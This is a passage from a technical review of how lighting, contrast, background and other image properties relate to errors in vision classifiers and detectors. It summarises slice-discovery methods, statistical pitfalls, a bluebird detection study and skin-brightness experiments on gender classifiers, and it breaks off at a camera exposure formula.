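Real photographs include too few examples of unusual lighting, but researchers can generate as many as they want. Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, did this for 100 ImageNet classes. They asked the language model GPT-4 for easy, medium and hard versions of ten attributes, then used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make 12 images for each combination of class, attribute and difficulty, 36,000 in all. For occlusion, an easy image of a dog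 shows the whole animal, while a hard one might show only its snout and one eye in a pile of leaves.

Ten people compared pairs drawn from 900 of the images. Their judgements of difficulty had a correlation of 0.87 with the intended levels. The researchers then tested a ResNet, a transformer and a ConvNeXt, each in an ordinary and a CLIP version. The table gives the average accuracy of these six networks, in per cent:

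| Attribute | Easy | Medium | Hard | Drop from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 76 | 66 | 37 | 39 |
| Quality (blur, noise, resolution) | 83 | 67 | 42 | 41 |
| Texture | 66 | 61 | 19 | 46 |
| Lighting | 79 | 66 | 28 | 51 |
| Occlusion | 81 | 65 | 28 | 53 |
| Viewpoint | 81 | 66 | 22 | 59 |
| Style | 78 | 61 | 17 | 62 |
| Size | 99 | 74 | 3 | 95 |

Colour lowers accuracy the least of the ten attributes, and hard colour images are about twice as easy for the networks as hard texture or style images. Colour also had a much lower error ratio than texture in ImageNet-X. Lighting lowers accuracy about as much as occlusion does. This is consistent with ViT's error ratios of 1.83 for darker photographs and 1.99 for objects blocked by other objects, although Huang and colleagues combine brighter and darker images in one attribute.

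The stronger networks were much more accurate on the hard lighting images. ConvNeXt was 45% accurate on them, compared with 14% for the ordinary ResNet. The gap was smaller on hard style images, where ConvNeXt was 21% accurate and the ResNet 7%.

The comparison between attributes depends on which changes GPT-4 classed as hard. A hard change in lighting may not be as severe as a hard change in texture, just as severity 5 in ImageNet-C is not equally severe for every corruption. Even the easy texture images were 33 points harder than the easy size images, so the sets must differ in other ways too.

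Huang and colleagues report that the generator often drew other breeds when they asked for an African hunting dog, and sometimes left out the occlusion they had requested. They removed some of these images by hand. The generator made each image from scratch instead of editing an existing one, so a hard lighting image may also have a different pose or background from the easy one. The drop of 51 points therefore applies to whole scenes generated from descriptions of difficult lighting, and it can't be converted into an effect of mean brightness.

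## Searching automatically for features that mark errors

A program can search thousands of features for those that go with errors, instead of using only the 16 factors on the ImageNet-X form. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, which does this for ImageNet classifiers. None of the paper's published rules is about overall brightness or contrast, but this is evidence that these properties matter little only if Barlow could have found them.

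### How Barlow arrives at a rule

Barlow takes its features from a second network, a ResNet-50 used only to describe the images. This network was trained to label photographs whose pixels had been altered, within a fixed limit, to increase its error as much as possible. Singla and colleagues chose such a "robust" network because people can usually recognise what its features respond to. Its last layer before the label has 2,048 features, each of which is the average response to some pattern across all positions in the image.

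The program then groups the photographs by either their ImageNet label or the classifier's prediction. Grouping by label shows which of the photographs labelled "goldfish" the classifier misses. To find false alarms, the program groups by prediction, which collects every photograph that the classifier calls a goldfish.

Within each group, Barlow keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information with failure. If $E$ records whether the classifier is right or wrong and $F$ is a feature, their mutual information is

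$$I(F;E)=H(E)-H(E\mid F)$$

Here $H(E)$ is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcomes, and $H(E\mid F)$ is the average entropy that remains once the feature's value is known. A feature unrelated to errors has a mutual information of 0 bits.

Finally, Barlow fits a decision tree, which splits the photographs by asking whether one feature is above or below a cut-off, then splits the resulting sets again, up to three times. Each path through the tree is a rule, and the photographs at its end form a leaf. Three numbers describe a rule:

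- the base error rate, the share of the whole group that the classifier gets wrong
- the error rate in the leaf
- the error coverage, the share of the group's errors that fall in the leaf

Singla and colleagues counted a rule as useful if its leaf had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the base rate and covered more than 20% of the errors. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the top leaf met both criteria in 90% of classes with three-level trees grouped by label, but in only 21% with one-level trees grouped by prediction.

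### The rule for tiger cats

One of their rules for the ordinary ResNet-50 concerns tiger cats, a class of striped domestic cats. The rule uses a feature that they named "face close up" and has a single cut-off. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, which gives these approximate counts:

| "Face close up" feature | Photographs | Errors | Error rate (%) | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
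| Below 0.2036 | 329 | 288 | 87.5 | 44.6 |
| 0.2036 or above | 971 | 358 | 36.9 | 55.4 |
| All | 1,300 | 646 | 49.7 | 100 |

Before the split, correct and incorrect predictions are almost equally common, so the entropy is 1.00 bit. After the split it averages 0.85 bits, so the rule provides 0.15 bits of information about failure. As a yes-or-no marker of errors on tiger cats, the rule has an AUC of 0.69, about as good as Drenkow and Unberath's task-guided score. But it applies only to photographs already known to show tiger cats.

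Rules grouped by prediction avoid this problem, because the classifier's prediction is already known. When the same ResNet-50 predicts "Rhodesian ridgeback" (a breed of dog), its error rate rises from 21% to 32% if the "dog collar" feature is low. The published figures for the eleven rules of this kind imply AUCs from 0.60, for the ridgeback, to 0.78. These values overstate how well the rules predict errors, because the researchers picked the examples and measured them on the photographs used to fit the trees, which the classifier had also seen in training. The researchers say the rules are meant to guide engineers, not to predict failures.

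The rules also depend on the classifier. For a robust ResNet-50, the tiger cat rule uses a "green background" feature instead. That network gets 88% of tiger cats wrong when the feature is low and about 23% when it is high.

### Forty-four rules, none of them global

The paper lists 44 rules, eleven for each combination of two networks and two groupings. Judging by the names that the researchers gave the features, they divide as follows:

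| Level | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0 | – |
| Regional | 7 | greenery around a monastery, water around a swimsuit, a window near a seat belt |
| Regional and object-level | 2 | a brown titi monkey on a green background |
| Object-level | 35 | the buckle of a purse, the handle of a pitcher, a close-up of a face |

Fifteen of the names mention a colour, but always the colour of an object or its background. Images of hogs with a low value for "pinkish animal" have an error rate of 68%, compared with 33% for all images of hogs. For images of trench coats with a low value for "light color coat", the rate is 32%, compared with 13% overall. This fits the earlier finding that colour matters when it is evidence for a particular class.

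It is much weaker evidence that global properties are unimportant. The describing network learned to tell classes apart, and overall brightness hardly helps with that, so it may have no feature that tracks brightness well. The names also favour local explanations, because people chose them after looking at heatmaps, which show where in an image a feature responds, and people tend to name the object there. A light coat photographed at dusk has low pixel values too, so some of the errors under "light color coat" could come from poor light.

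The ranking of the rules is a bigger obstacle. Barlow picks the leaf with the highest product of error rate and error coverage, which is 0.39 for the tiger cat rule. The ImageNet-X annotators marked only about 1% of validation photographs as darker. In a class with that share of dark photographs and an error rate of 24%, the dark photographs could account for at most 4% of the errors even if the classifier failed on all of them, so their product could not exceed 0.04. Searching one class at a time makes this worse, because a property that slightly raises the error rate in all 1,000 classes may never rank first in any of them. The published rules also have only one cut-off each, so they can't describe errors at both ends of a brightness scale.

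A fairer test would be easy to run by adding mean grey value and RMS contrast to the 2,048 features and using the tree to search all classes together. The 44 rules show that parts, backgrounds and colours matter for particular classes, but brightness and contrast remain almost untested.

### Searching a list fixed in advance

Barlow is one of many methods for slice discovery, the search for describable subsets of images on which a model does badly. Newer methods often start from descriptions in words. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) sort these descriptions by whether they concern the main object, the background, or properties of the whole image such as lighting, noise and resolution. They criticise earlier methods for concentrating on the main object and often overlooking the other two.

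*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of dimensions that safety experts could draw up. CLIP assigns each image a value on every dimension, such as "hat" or "no hat". A program called SliceLine then scores every group of images that share one value or a pair of values.

CLIP makes mistakes, so the method also corrects the error rates. Suppose it sorts photographs into dark and not dark. Let $a$ and $b$ be the classifier's error rates on the two sets, and $p$ and $q$ the shares of the two sets that CLIP sorted correctly. The corrected error rate on dark photographs is

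$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{dark})=\frac{aq-b(1-p)}{p+q-1}$$

If the classifier gets 20% of the "dark" set and 8% of the other set wrong, and CLIP sorted 60% of the first set and 95% of the second correctly, the corrected error rate for dark photographs is 29%. The formula assumes that the classifier fails equally often on dark photographs that CLIP sorted correctly and on those it missed. This is especially doubtful for lighting because poor light also makes CLIP's labels less accurate, as Gannamaneni and colleagues point out.

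They tested one classifier, a transformer, on recognising people in 202,599 photographs of celebrities. All seven of its worst slices involved hats. With the dataset's own labels, which are more reliable than CLIP's, the error rate was 69% for women in hats, compared with 5.6% overall. The classifier often output the label "artifact", presumably because it treated the hat as the main object.

The other three tests cover pedestrians in street and railway scenes, using one detector and two segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. Neither lighting nor contrast was on the lists of properties for the four tests, so no slice based on them could rank. The pedestrian list has gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and size, plus occlusion and construction work for some datasets. The researchers removed small pedestrians beforehand, partly because size could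 have dominated the results.

The detector's two worst slices were sharp but partly hidden pedestrians, with a corrected error rate of 22%, and sharp pedestrians in dark clothing, with 21%, compared with an average of 5.7%. Its five worst slices all contained "not blurry", and it would be strange if sharpness made people harder to detect. Poor labels are a likelier explanation. Only 48% of the pedestrians that CLIP labelled as sharp were sharp, and 71% of those it labelled as blurry were blurry. With these values, the formula multiplies the observed difference between the two sets by 1/(0.48 + 0.71 − 1), or about 5. Each percentage comes from 60 pedestrians, so the true multiplier could be as low as 3 or as high as 50.

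The five worst slices for one segmentation model all involved dark skin, although CLIP was right about dark skin only 55% of the time on that dataset. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that this dataset and one other contain many night or grey-toned scenes. In the third dataset, which is brighter, age was the main weakness. Lighting is therefore only an after-the-fact explanation. A person in dark clothes at night may be hard to detect because they contrast little with the background. Measuring contrast inside each person's bounding box, as Arriaga Santana and colleagues did for bluebirds, could test this.

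### Failures of single objects

A rule about a whole image can hide why a detector missed one object in it. *GH-ESD* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, a different team from the one behind ALERT, therefore searches for slices made up of individual objects. A language model describes possible causes of failure, such as "bicycle at night", and other descriptions come from image captions. A vision-language model then scores each object from 0 to 1 by how well it fits each description. GH-ESD keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

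The team tested the method on about 12,000 images in which three experts had defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. None of the slices concerns lighting or overall contrast. The closest are blurry faces that detectors miss and ties whose outlines are unclear because their colour blends into the surroundings. For a rival method, HiBug, the team listed 26 attributes, including lighting, colour contrast, sharpness, size and occlusion. The paper gives only HiBug's overall results and does not rank these attributes.

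The test images could hardly have revealed an effect of lighting. To get clean test data, the team replaced the models' output with the correct answer for every object outside the 42 slices. If a detector missed a car only because the street was dark, this step erased the error.

The same choice affects the comparison with HiBug2, which does consider lighting. An automatic judge found that 74% of GH-ESD's 102 slices matched one of the experts' slices, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. A correct slice about dark images would have counted against either method, because the experts had not defined one.

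### How a long search produces false findings

Suppose a classifier gets 20% of all images wrong, and a program examines 1,000 slices that each contain ten images and are unrelated to the errors. By chance, the classifier will get at least half the images wrong in about 33 of them. With 100 images in each slice, an error rate that high would almost never occur by chance. *FreaAI* (2021) warns that small slices are more likely to be artefacts. Chen and colleagues drop slices with fewer than ten images, as well as slices on which the model does better than on the larger slice they belong to.

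Testing many slices can produce false findings even when each slice is large. Nine yes-or-no dimensions give 18 slices defined by one value and 144 defined by two, 162 in all. If none is related to errors and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, about eight will look significant. Adding combinations of three raises the total to 834 slices and the expected number of false findings to about 42.

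To guard against this, Barlow limits the number of features, the depth of the tree and the share of errors a rule may leave uncovered. Luck does not plausibly explain the tiger cat rule, because a random 329 of the 1,300 photographs would contain about 163 errors, give or take 8, while the leaf contains 288. The true difference could still be smaller than the published one, because the program chose the feature and cut-off that best separated these photographs. Testing the rule on new photographs would show how much smaller.

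Gannamaneni and colleagues set a minimum slice size of 1% of the data and, in most tests, a minimum error rate of 1.5 times the average. SliceLine also penalises small slices. For a slice $S$ of a dataset $D$, with error rates $e_S$ and $e_D$, the score is

$$0.95\,\frac{e_S-e_D}{e_D}-0.05\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|}$$

None of this adjusts for the number of slices searched, and the penalty would make the search miss rare lighting conditions. If 1% of photographs are dark, as in ImageNet-X, the penalty is 4.95, and the score is positive only if the error rate on dark photographs is more than six times the average. The ratios in ImageNet-X were between 1.1 and 1.8. In a driving dataset where 40% of the images are night scenes, a ratio of 1.1 would be enough for a positive score.

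Statistical corrections adjust for the number of tests directly. Slice Finder, the program in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), uses α-investing. It starts with an allowance for false findings, uses part of it on each test, and adds some back after each significant result. This limits the expected number of false findings relative to all findings, and the user doesn't have to fix the number of tests in advance.

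GH-ESD's main test sorts the objects by score, fits a line to the errors within each of many overlapping windows, and keeps the proposal if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This is less strict than it sounds, because a few objects can produce a steep slope by chance. If a window held five objects with scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector missed only the last, the slope would be 20. A second version of the test requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It performed about equally well, and its results held up after a correction for multiple tests.

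Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, measured false findings by building classifiers with known weaknesses. They trained networks to detect whether an artificial image contained a square, and deliberately mislabelled certain kinds of training image. Barlow found 43% of the true weaknesses, and 3% of the slices it reported were false. Spotlight, which looks for clusters of errors, found 79% of the weaknesses, but 9% of its slices were false.

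A slice can also be misleading when its errors are real. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A program that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and a developer who sees nothing but zebras with people in that slice will conclude that the classifier always fails on them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites evidence that real models often do no worse than usual on the complete set of images that fit a slice's description. A developer can compute brightness and contrast for every photograph, and so can measure the error rate on all the dark ones without a search program.

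## Measuring the frame and the object separately in bluebird detection

Arriaga Santana and colleagues computed brightness and contrast over the full frame and again inside the box around each bird, then counted how many birds five models found at each level. An error rate for dark photographs alone doesn't show whether the darkness of the whole frame matters or only that of the bird. The models are detectors and segmentation models, not classifiers, so some misses may be birds that a model detected but outlined badly, a mistake that a classifier can't make.

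### 529 birds in four recordings

The frames come from fixed cameras aimed at nest boxes in a Mexican national park. For the error analysis, the researchers marked 529 Western bluebirds in 505 frames from four recording sessions. They describe a bird's relative size by

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{wh}{WH}}$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of its box, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the frame, 3,840 and 2,160 pixels. All 529 birds had values between 1/32 and 1/8, so even the largest box covered no more than about 1.6% of the frame. Darkening every pixel in such a box by 100 grey levels would lower the brightness of the frame by only 1.6. The whole-frame statistics therefore describe almost nothing but the background.

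The researchers fine-tuned the detectors YOLO-World and RT-DETR and the segmentation model Mask R-CNN by training them further on other bluebird recordings. They also tested SAM 3, a segmentation model that finds objects from a text prompt, and YOLO-World without fine-tuning.

For each measure, they sorted the birds into quantile bands and calculated each band's recall, the share of its birds that a model found. The published percentages are consistent with three bands of about 175 birds each. The tables show the band with the lowest recall, its recall in per cent and, in brackets, how many percentage points it falls below the best band.

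| Model | Worst band, brightness of the frame | Worst band, brightness inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, fine-tuned | neutral, 85.6 (12.1) | dark, 77.7 (20.6) |
| RT-DETR, fine-tuned | dark, 84.0 (15.4) | dark, 77.7 (20.6) |
| Mask R-CNN, fine-tuned | neutral, 93.7 (5.2) | bright, 95.6 (2.7) |
| YOLO-World, not fine-tuned | bright, 22.8 (24.7) | dark, 19.4 (26.0) |
| SAM 3, not fine-tuned | neutral, 83.9 (11.6) | dark, 86.3 (8.0) |

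| Model | Worst band, contrast of the frame | Worst band, contrast inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, fine-tuned | medium, 86.2 (8.7) | low, 86.9 (7.0) |
| RT-DETR, fine-tuned | medium, 84.5 (10.9) | low, 85.7 (9.3) |
| Mask R-CNN, fine-tuned | low, 94.3 (4.0) | low, 93.7 (5.7) |
| YOLO-World, not fine-tuned | high, 21.7 (20.0) | low, 17.7 (38.4) |
| SAM 3, not fine-tuned | low, 87.4 (4.2) | low, 81.1 (13.9) |

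All five models missed the most birds when contrast inside the box around the bird was low. When contrast was measured over the whole frame, two models did worst at medium contrast, two at low and one at high. Similarly, four models did worst when the bird was dark, but only one did worst when the whole frame was dark.

The object-level measures are more consistent in direction, but their gaps aren't always larger. For RT-DETR and the fine-tuned YOLO-World, the gap in frame contrast was slightly larger than the gap in contrast inside the box.

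The same holds for predicting individual misses. For the YOLO-World model without fine-tuning, ranking the bands by recall gives an AUC of about 0.70 for contrast inside the box and 0.60 for frame contrast, if the bands are equal in size. For RT-DETR, the values are about 0.62 and 0.64. All four are somewhat too high, because the ranking is tested on the same birds used to create it.

Contrast inside the box is only a rough measure of the contrast between the bird and its surroundings. A box includes some background in its corners, so its contrast is low only if the bird has little pattern and resembles that background. A strongly marked bird can have high contrast inside its box and still blend in with dappled leaves.

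### How large a gap chance would produce

The gap between the best and worst bands is never negative, so some gap appears even when a measure has nothing to do with the misses. If a model finds 90% of the birds and each band contains 176 of them, the average gap from chance alone is about

$$1.69\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{176}}=0.038$$

or 3.8 percentage points. The factor 1.69 is the average distance between the largest and smallest of three random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. One time in twenty, chance would produce a gap of more than about 7.5 points. Both values depend on a model's overall recall:

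| Model | Overall recall (%) | Average chance gap | Chance exceeds this 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| RT-DETR, fine-tuned | 90.4 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| YOLO-World, not fine-tuned | 31.6 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| SAM 3, not fine-tuned | 90.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

By this standard, the gap for contrast inside the box is larger than chance would usually produce for four of the five models. The same is true of the gap for frame contrast for three models and the gap for frame brightness for all five, although the worst brightness band varies from model to model.

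These limits are too lenient because they treat the 529 birds as independent. Frames from one session share a camera position, a background and often the same birds. If the birds came in groups of four, and all four always fell in the same band and were always found or missed together, the gaps expected by chance would double. Of the ten contrast gaps, only the 38.4-point gap for the YOLO-World model without fine-tuning would still exceed the limit.

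The agreement between the five models is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each model's worst band were random, the chance of all five sharing one would be 1 in 81. But the models were tested on the same birds, and two of them are versions of YOLO-World, so they probably miss many of the same birds. The researchers also compared nine measures, which made a coincidence more likely. The result for contrast inside the box is plausible, but it needs repeating on more than four sessions.

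### Size, blur, clutter and crowding

Four of the other measures gave these results, in the same format:

| Model | Relative size | Sharpness inside the box | Clutter in the background | Birds in the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, fine-tuned | very small, 78.3 (21.1) | medium, 87.4 (7.1) | cluttered, 79.4 (18.3) | more than one, 72.9 (19.4) |
| RT-DETR, fine-tuned | very small, 83.5 (15.2) | medium, 85.1 (11.6) | cluttered, 76.7 (22.8) | more than one, 87.5 (3.1) |
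| Mask R-CNN, fine-tuned | large, 93.2 (6.1) | blurred, 93.7 (6.3) | moderate, 94.3 (4.1) | more than one, 89.6 (7.9) |
| YOLO-World, not fine-tuned | very small, 17.4 (33.4) | blurred, 20.0 (30.6) | clean, 23.4 (24.3) | more than one, 10.4 (23.3) |
| SAM 3, not fine-tuned | very small, 85.2 (10.8) | blurred, 84.6 (10.4) | cluttered, 86.1 (8.7) | more than one, 87.5 (2.9) |

Very small birds were the hardest for four of the five models, but Arriaga Santana and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't explain the failures. They base this on average precision, a score that combines misses, false alarms and how well the boxes fit. The fine-tuned YOLO-World scored about the same on smaller and larger birds (0.52 and 0.53), while the version without fine-tuning scored 0.11 on smaller birds and 0.21 on larger ones. The comparison used only two wide size bands, with 350 and 179 birds, so it could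 have missed a problem confined to the smallest birds.

The researchers measured background clutter, a regional feature, as the share of background pixels that lie on an edge. RT-DETR's gap for clutter, 22.8 points, is larger than its gap for any measure of brightness or contrast. A detector can therefore miss a bird because of the background even if the brightness and contrast of the frame matter little. Crowding and contrast inside the box were the only measures for which all five models had the same worst band. However, judging by the percentages, only 48 birds shared a frame with another, and the gaps of about 3 points for RT-DETR and SAM 3 are no larger than chance would produce.

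Some of these measures overlap because of how they are defined. The sharpness score is the variance of the Laplacian, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. Halving the contrast of a sharp bird halves those differences and cuts the score to a quarter, so a low-contrast bird may count as blurred.

### When dark frames contain smaller birds

Overlap of another kind arises when a confounder such as size varies along with brightness. In this invented example, dark frames have more misses only because the birds in them are smaller:

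| | Small birds missed | Large birds missed | All birds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark frames | 90 of 300 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Bright frames | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

The detector misses 30% of small birds and 10% of large ones, whatever the brightness of the frame. But three quarters of the birds in dark frames are small, compared with a quarter of those in bright frames, so the overall miss rate is 10 points higher in dark frames. This could happen if one camera stood far from a nest in deep shade. Photographing the same birds from the same place under different light would keep their size in the image constant and remove the difference.

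Darkness still predicts misses in this example, with an AUC of 0.58. The prediction is useful as long as dark frames contain smaller birds, and it fails once someone moves the camera closer. Brightening the frames would not help the detector.

Researchers can separate the frame from the object in four ways. They can measure both and compare the results, match images on one property and compare the other, include both in a regression, or alter one region and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The band tables use the first and simplest method, which would be misleading in the invented example because it would show a 10-point gap for darkness and a 20-point gap for size, as if both mattered.

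### Matching and regression

Matching compares each bird in a dark frame with a bird of the same size in a bright frame. In the invented example, the average difference within these pairs would be zero, so darkness has no effect when size is held constant.

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) matched pedestrians on several properties at once in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*. Their data covered 24,424 pedestrians in simulated street scenes, with a score for how well a segmentation model had outlined each one. The model did worse on some of the simulator's pedestrian figures than on others. To compare two groups, an algorithm paired each pedestrian in the smaller group with the most similar one in the other, judging by properties such as distance from the car, position in the image and how much of the person was visible. It dropped pairs that were too dissimilar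 and averaged the differences in score across the rest. If the matched difference is much smaller than the raw one, the figure is probably not the cause. Only some of the differences turned out to be due to the figure.

Matching can only remove differences in recorded properties. The pedestrian table had no column for brightness, so matched pedestrians could still differ in lighting. For the bluebirds, the best match would be a bird of similar size and contrast in a brighter frame from the same session. There may be few such pairs, because the trials lasted only about 13 minutes and the light may barely have changed.

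A regression uses all the images and estimates the effect of each property with the others held constant. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, give three conditions for reading such an estimate as a causal effect:

- The shape of the model fits the data reasonably well.
- The model includes every relevant property, so there are no hidden confounders.
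- The model excludes properties that the one under study influences.

The last condition creates a problem when a regression includes both the frame and the object. Dimming the light reduces both the brightness of the frame and the contrast of the bird. If every pixel value halves, so does the contrast inside the box. When a regression holds that contrast constant, the coefficient for the frame excludes the harm that dim light does by making the bird harder to distinguish. The coefficient is therefore suitable for deciding whether the frame matters apart from the object, but not for deciding whether a brighter lamp would help.

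For each model, Arriaga Santana and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with six properties and a separate term for each session. The coefficients for brightness and contrast were negative for all five models, so the models found fewer birds as either property increased. This seems to contradict the results by band, where the models usually did worst on dark birds and on low contrast inside the box. The researchers don't say whether they used the values for the frame or for the box.

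The size of the coefficients suggests an explanation. RT-DETR's coefficient for brightness was −2.95 per standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation would therefore reduce a 90% chance of finding a bird to 32%, far below the model's recall in any brightness band. The standard deviation covers all four sessions, but the session terms absorb the differences between sessions, so the estimate relies on changes in brightness within a session. If these changes are small, a change of one standard deviation may never have occurred within a session. A straight-line term also can't describe recall that is lowest in the middle band.

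Mask R-CNN missed only 17 of the 529 birds, too few to estimate this many effects reliably. Its coefficients for brightness and contrast, −5.29 and −3.93, are the largest of all. The researchers warn that these values may be unstable. They describe the regression as exploratory and its coefficients as associations, not causal effects. They don't report the session terms, so it is unclear how much recall differed between sessions after allowing for the other properties.

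### Replacing the background

Altering only the background avoids these problems, because the object stays the same. Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, did this with the 5,000 validation photographs of COCO, a collection with 80 types of everyday object. In one test, he removed the background and kept all the objects in a photograph. In two others, he placed each object alone on a white background or on random noise. The table gives the average precision of four detectors on a scale from 0 to 100:

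| Detector | Original photographs | Background removed | One object on white | One object on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| RetinaNet | 40.0 | 39.8 | 33.1 | 32.7 |
| FCOS | 42.8 | 43.6 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |

The last two columns are the most relevant to global statistics. A small object on white gives a frame with a brightness near 255 and very little contrast. If the noise uses all grey values equally often, the same object on noise gives a brightness of about 128 and a contrast of about 74. Yet each detector's scores on the two backgrounds differ by less than 1.5 points, so the frame's brightness and contrast had little effect on average when the object stayed the same. The two backgrounds also differ in texture, which could have cancelled out an effect of brightness and contrast, but only if this happened for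 all four detectors.

The detectors lost the context around the objects. For small objects, FCOS's score fell from 26.5 in the original photographs to 22.1 with the background removed and 8.5 for single objects on white. For large objects, the score was slightly higher on white (55.2) than in the originals (54.5). The bluebirds are also small relative to the frame. If a detector relies on a branch or nest box to recognise a bird, making those surroundings too dark to see could cause a miss even if the bird stays clear.

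Borji also pasted nine kinds of object, including a bear, an oven and a surfboard, into 100 photographs from a collection of clothing images. Average precision, this time under a looser rule for how closely a box must fit, was 87 for bears but 6 for surfboards. He considers the overall result good. There are no scores for the same objects in their usual surroundings, so these figures don't measure how much the wrong background lowered precision.

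In one experiment, he trained a ResNet152 to name COCO objects from the contents of their boxes, and it was 86.7% accurate. When trained and tested on the surroundings alone, the network reached 69.7% with an area up to twice the size of the box and 63.4% with the rest of the photograph. Giving it both the object and its surroundings raised accuracy to 87.7% at best. A background, like the colour of a Granny Smith apple, can be good evidence for a class, but it adds little when the object is easy to see. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that damage to the object harms classifiers more than damage to the background.

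### Changing the brightness of skin

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs for classifying gender made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on anyone else. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) tested whether skin brightness was the cause, using 1,204 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's Watson classifier was correct for 82.5% of the 212 dark-skinned women and 98.5% of the 296 light-skinned women.

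As a predictor, skin type does well here. Among the women, it identifies Watson's errors with an AUC of about 0.76, better than any conventional quality score in Drenkow and Unberath's test. To find out whether skin brightness causes the errors, the researchers changed it in two ways:

1. They found the most common luminance (lightness) among the skin pixels, calculated how far it was from a chosen new value, and shifted the luminance by that amount.
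2. They reshaped the whole distribution of skin luminance to match that of a lighter or darker face, changing the image as little as possible. This looked more realistic but took up to a minute per image.

Lightening the photographs of dark-skinned women corrected the label for 5 of the 212 women with the simple shift and 9 with the reshaping. Darkening the photographs of light-skinned women caused errors for none of the 296 women with the shift and 2 with the reshaping. Muthukumar and colleagues' conclusion that skin type by itself has a minimal effect is slightly too strong, because nine corrections are about a quarter of the roughly 37 errors on dark-skinned women. Those corrections would raise accuracy by about 4 points, leaving most of the 16-point gap unexplained.

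The simple shift may not have isolated the skin, because the published formula adds the same amount to the luminance of every pixel, including clothes and background. If the shift was applied this way, the result is even more relevant to global brightness, since lightening the entire photograph corrected only five labels.

Hair length was an obvious confounder. Of the dark-skinned women, 72% had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women, and Watson did worse on short hair in both groups:

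| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% correct | 90% correct |
| Long hair | 92% correct | 99.5% correct |

If 46% of both groups had short hair, the gap in accuracy would shrink from about 15 points to 11, by these rounded figures, so hair length accounts for some of the gap but not most of it. The researchers also trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, and a gap of about 14 to 20 points remained. They suspect differences in facial features and make-up.

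Balakrishnan and colleagues changed skin tone, hair length and apparent gender in computer-generated faces to include combinations that are rare in the parliamentary photographs, such as light-skinned women with short hair. After removing unrealistic and ambiguous faces and those of children, they had 5,335 images. Skin tone had a negligible effect on how two classifiers performed on these faces, although both made the most errors on dark-skinned women in real photographs. Hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and gender all affected performance.

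Generated faces can have confounders too. The generator often added beards when lengthening men's hair, and earrings when turning a dark-skinned man into a woman. The researchers had people label the beards so that the regression could adjust for them, but noticed the earrings only after the labelling.

The same kind of experiment can also show a difference between groups. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces to test three models that predict whether two photographs show the same person. The models were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces. But changing a face's apparent ethnicity changes more than skin brightness, so this doesn't contradict the results for gender classifiers.

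Muthukumar (2019), in *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, repeated the skin-brightness test on an open-source classifier. Depending on the method, lightening the skin corrected the classifier's errors on 8 or 10 of 177 dark-skinned women, and darkening it caused errors on 2 or 6 of 271 light-skinned women. Both groups are smaller than before because the face-detection software had failed on 16.5% of the dark-skinned women and 8.4% of the light-skinned women. The test covers only the classifier, so it doesn't measure any effect of skin brightness on face detection. Muthukumar also acknowledges that the edits don't separate skin tone from the light falling on the face, and that some edited faces look unrealistic.

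## Retaking photographs under controlled light and exposure

Editing a photograph changes its pixel values but not the light that reached the camera. To vary that light, researchers at Seoul National University repeatedly photographed the same pictures in a dark room with different lamps and camera settings. The object, its pose and its background stay the same in every shot, so they can't confound the results.

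### How a camera sets the exposure

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, describe three settings that control how bright a photograph is:

- Shutter speed is the time for which the shutter stays open. A longer time lets in more light but blurs anything that moves.
- Aperture is the size of the lens opening, written as an f-number. A low f-number means a wide opening, which lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.
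- ISO is the sensor's sensitivity. A higher ISO brightens the image but can add noise.

Before the camera clips and adjusts the values, the brightness it records for a patch of the scene is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{L\,t\,S}{A^2}$$

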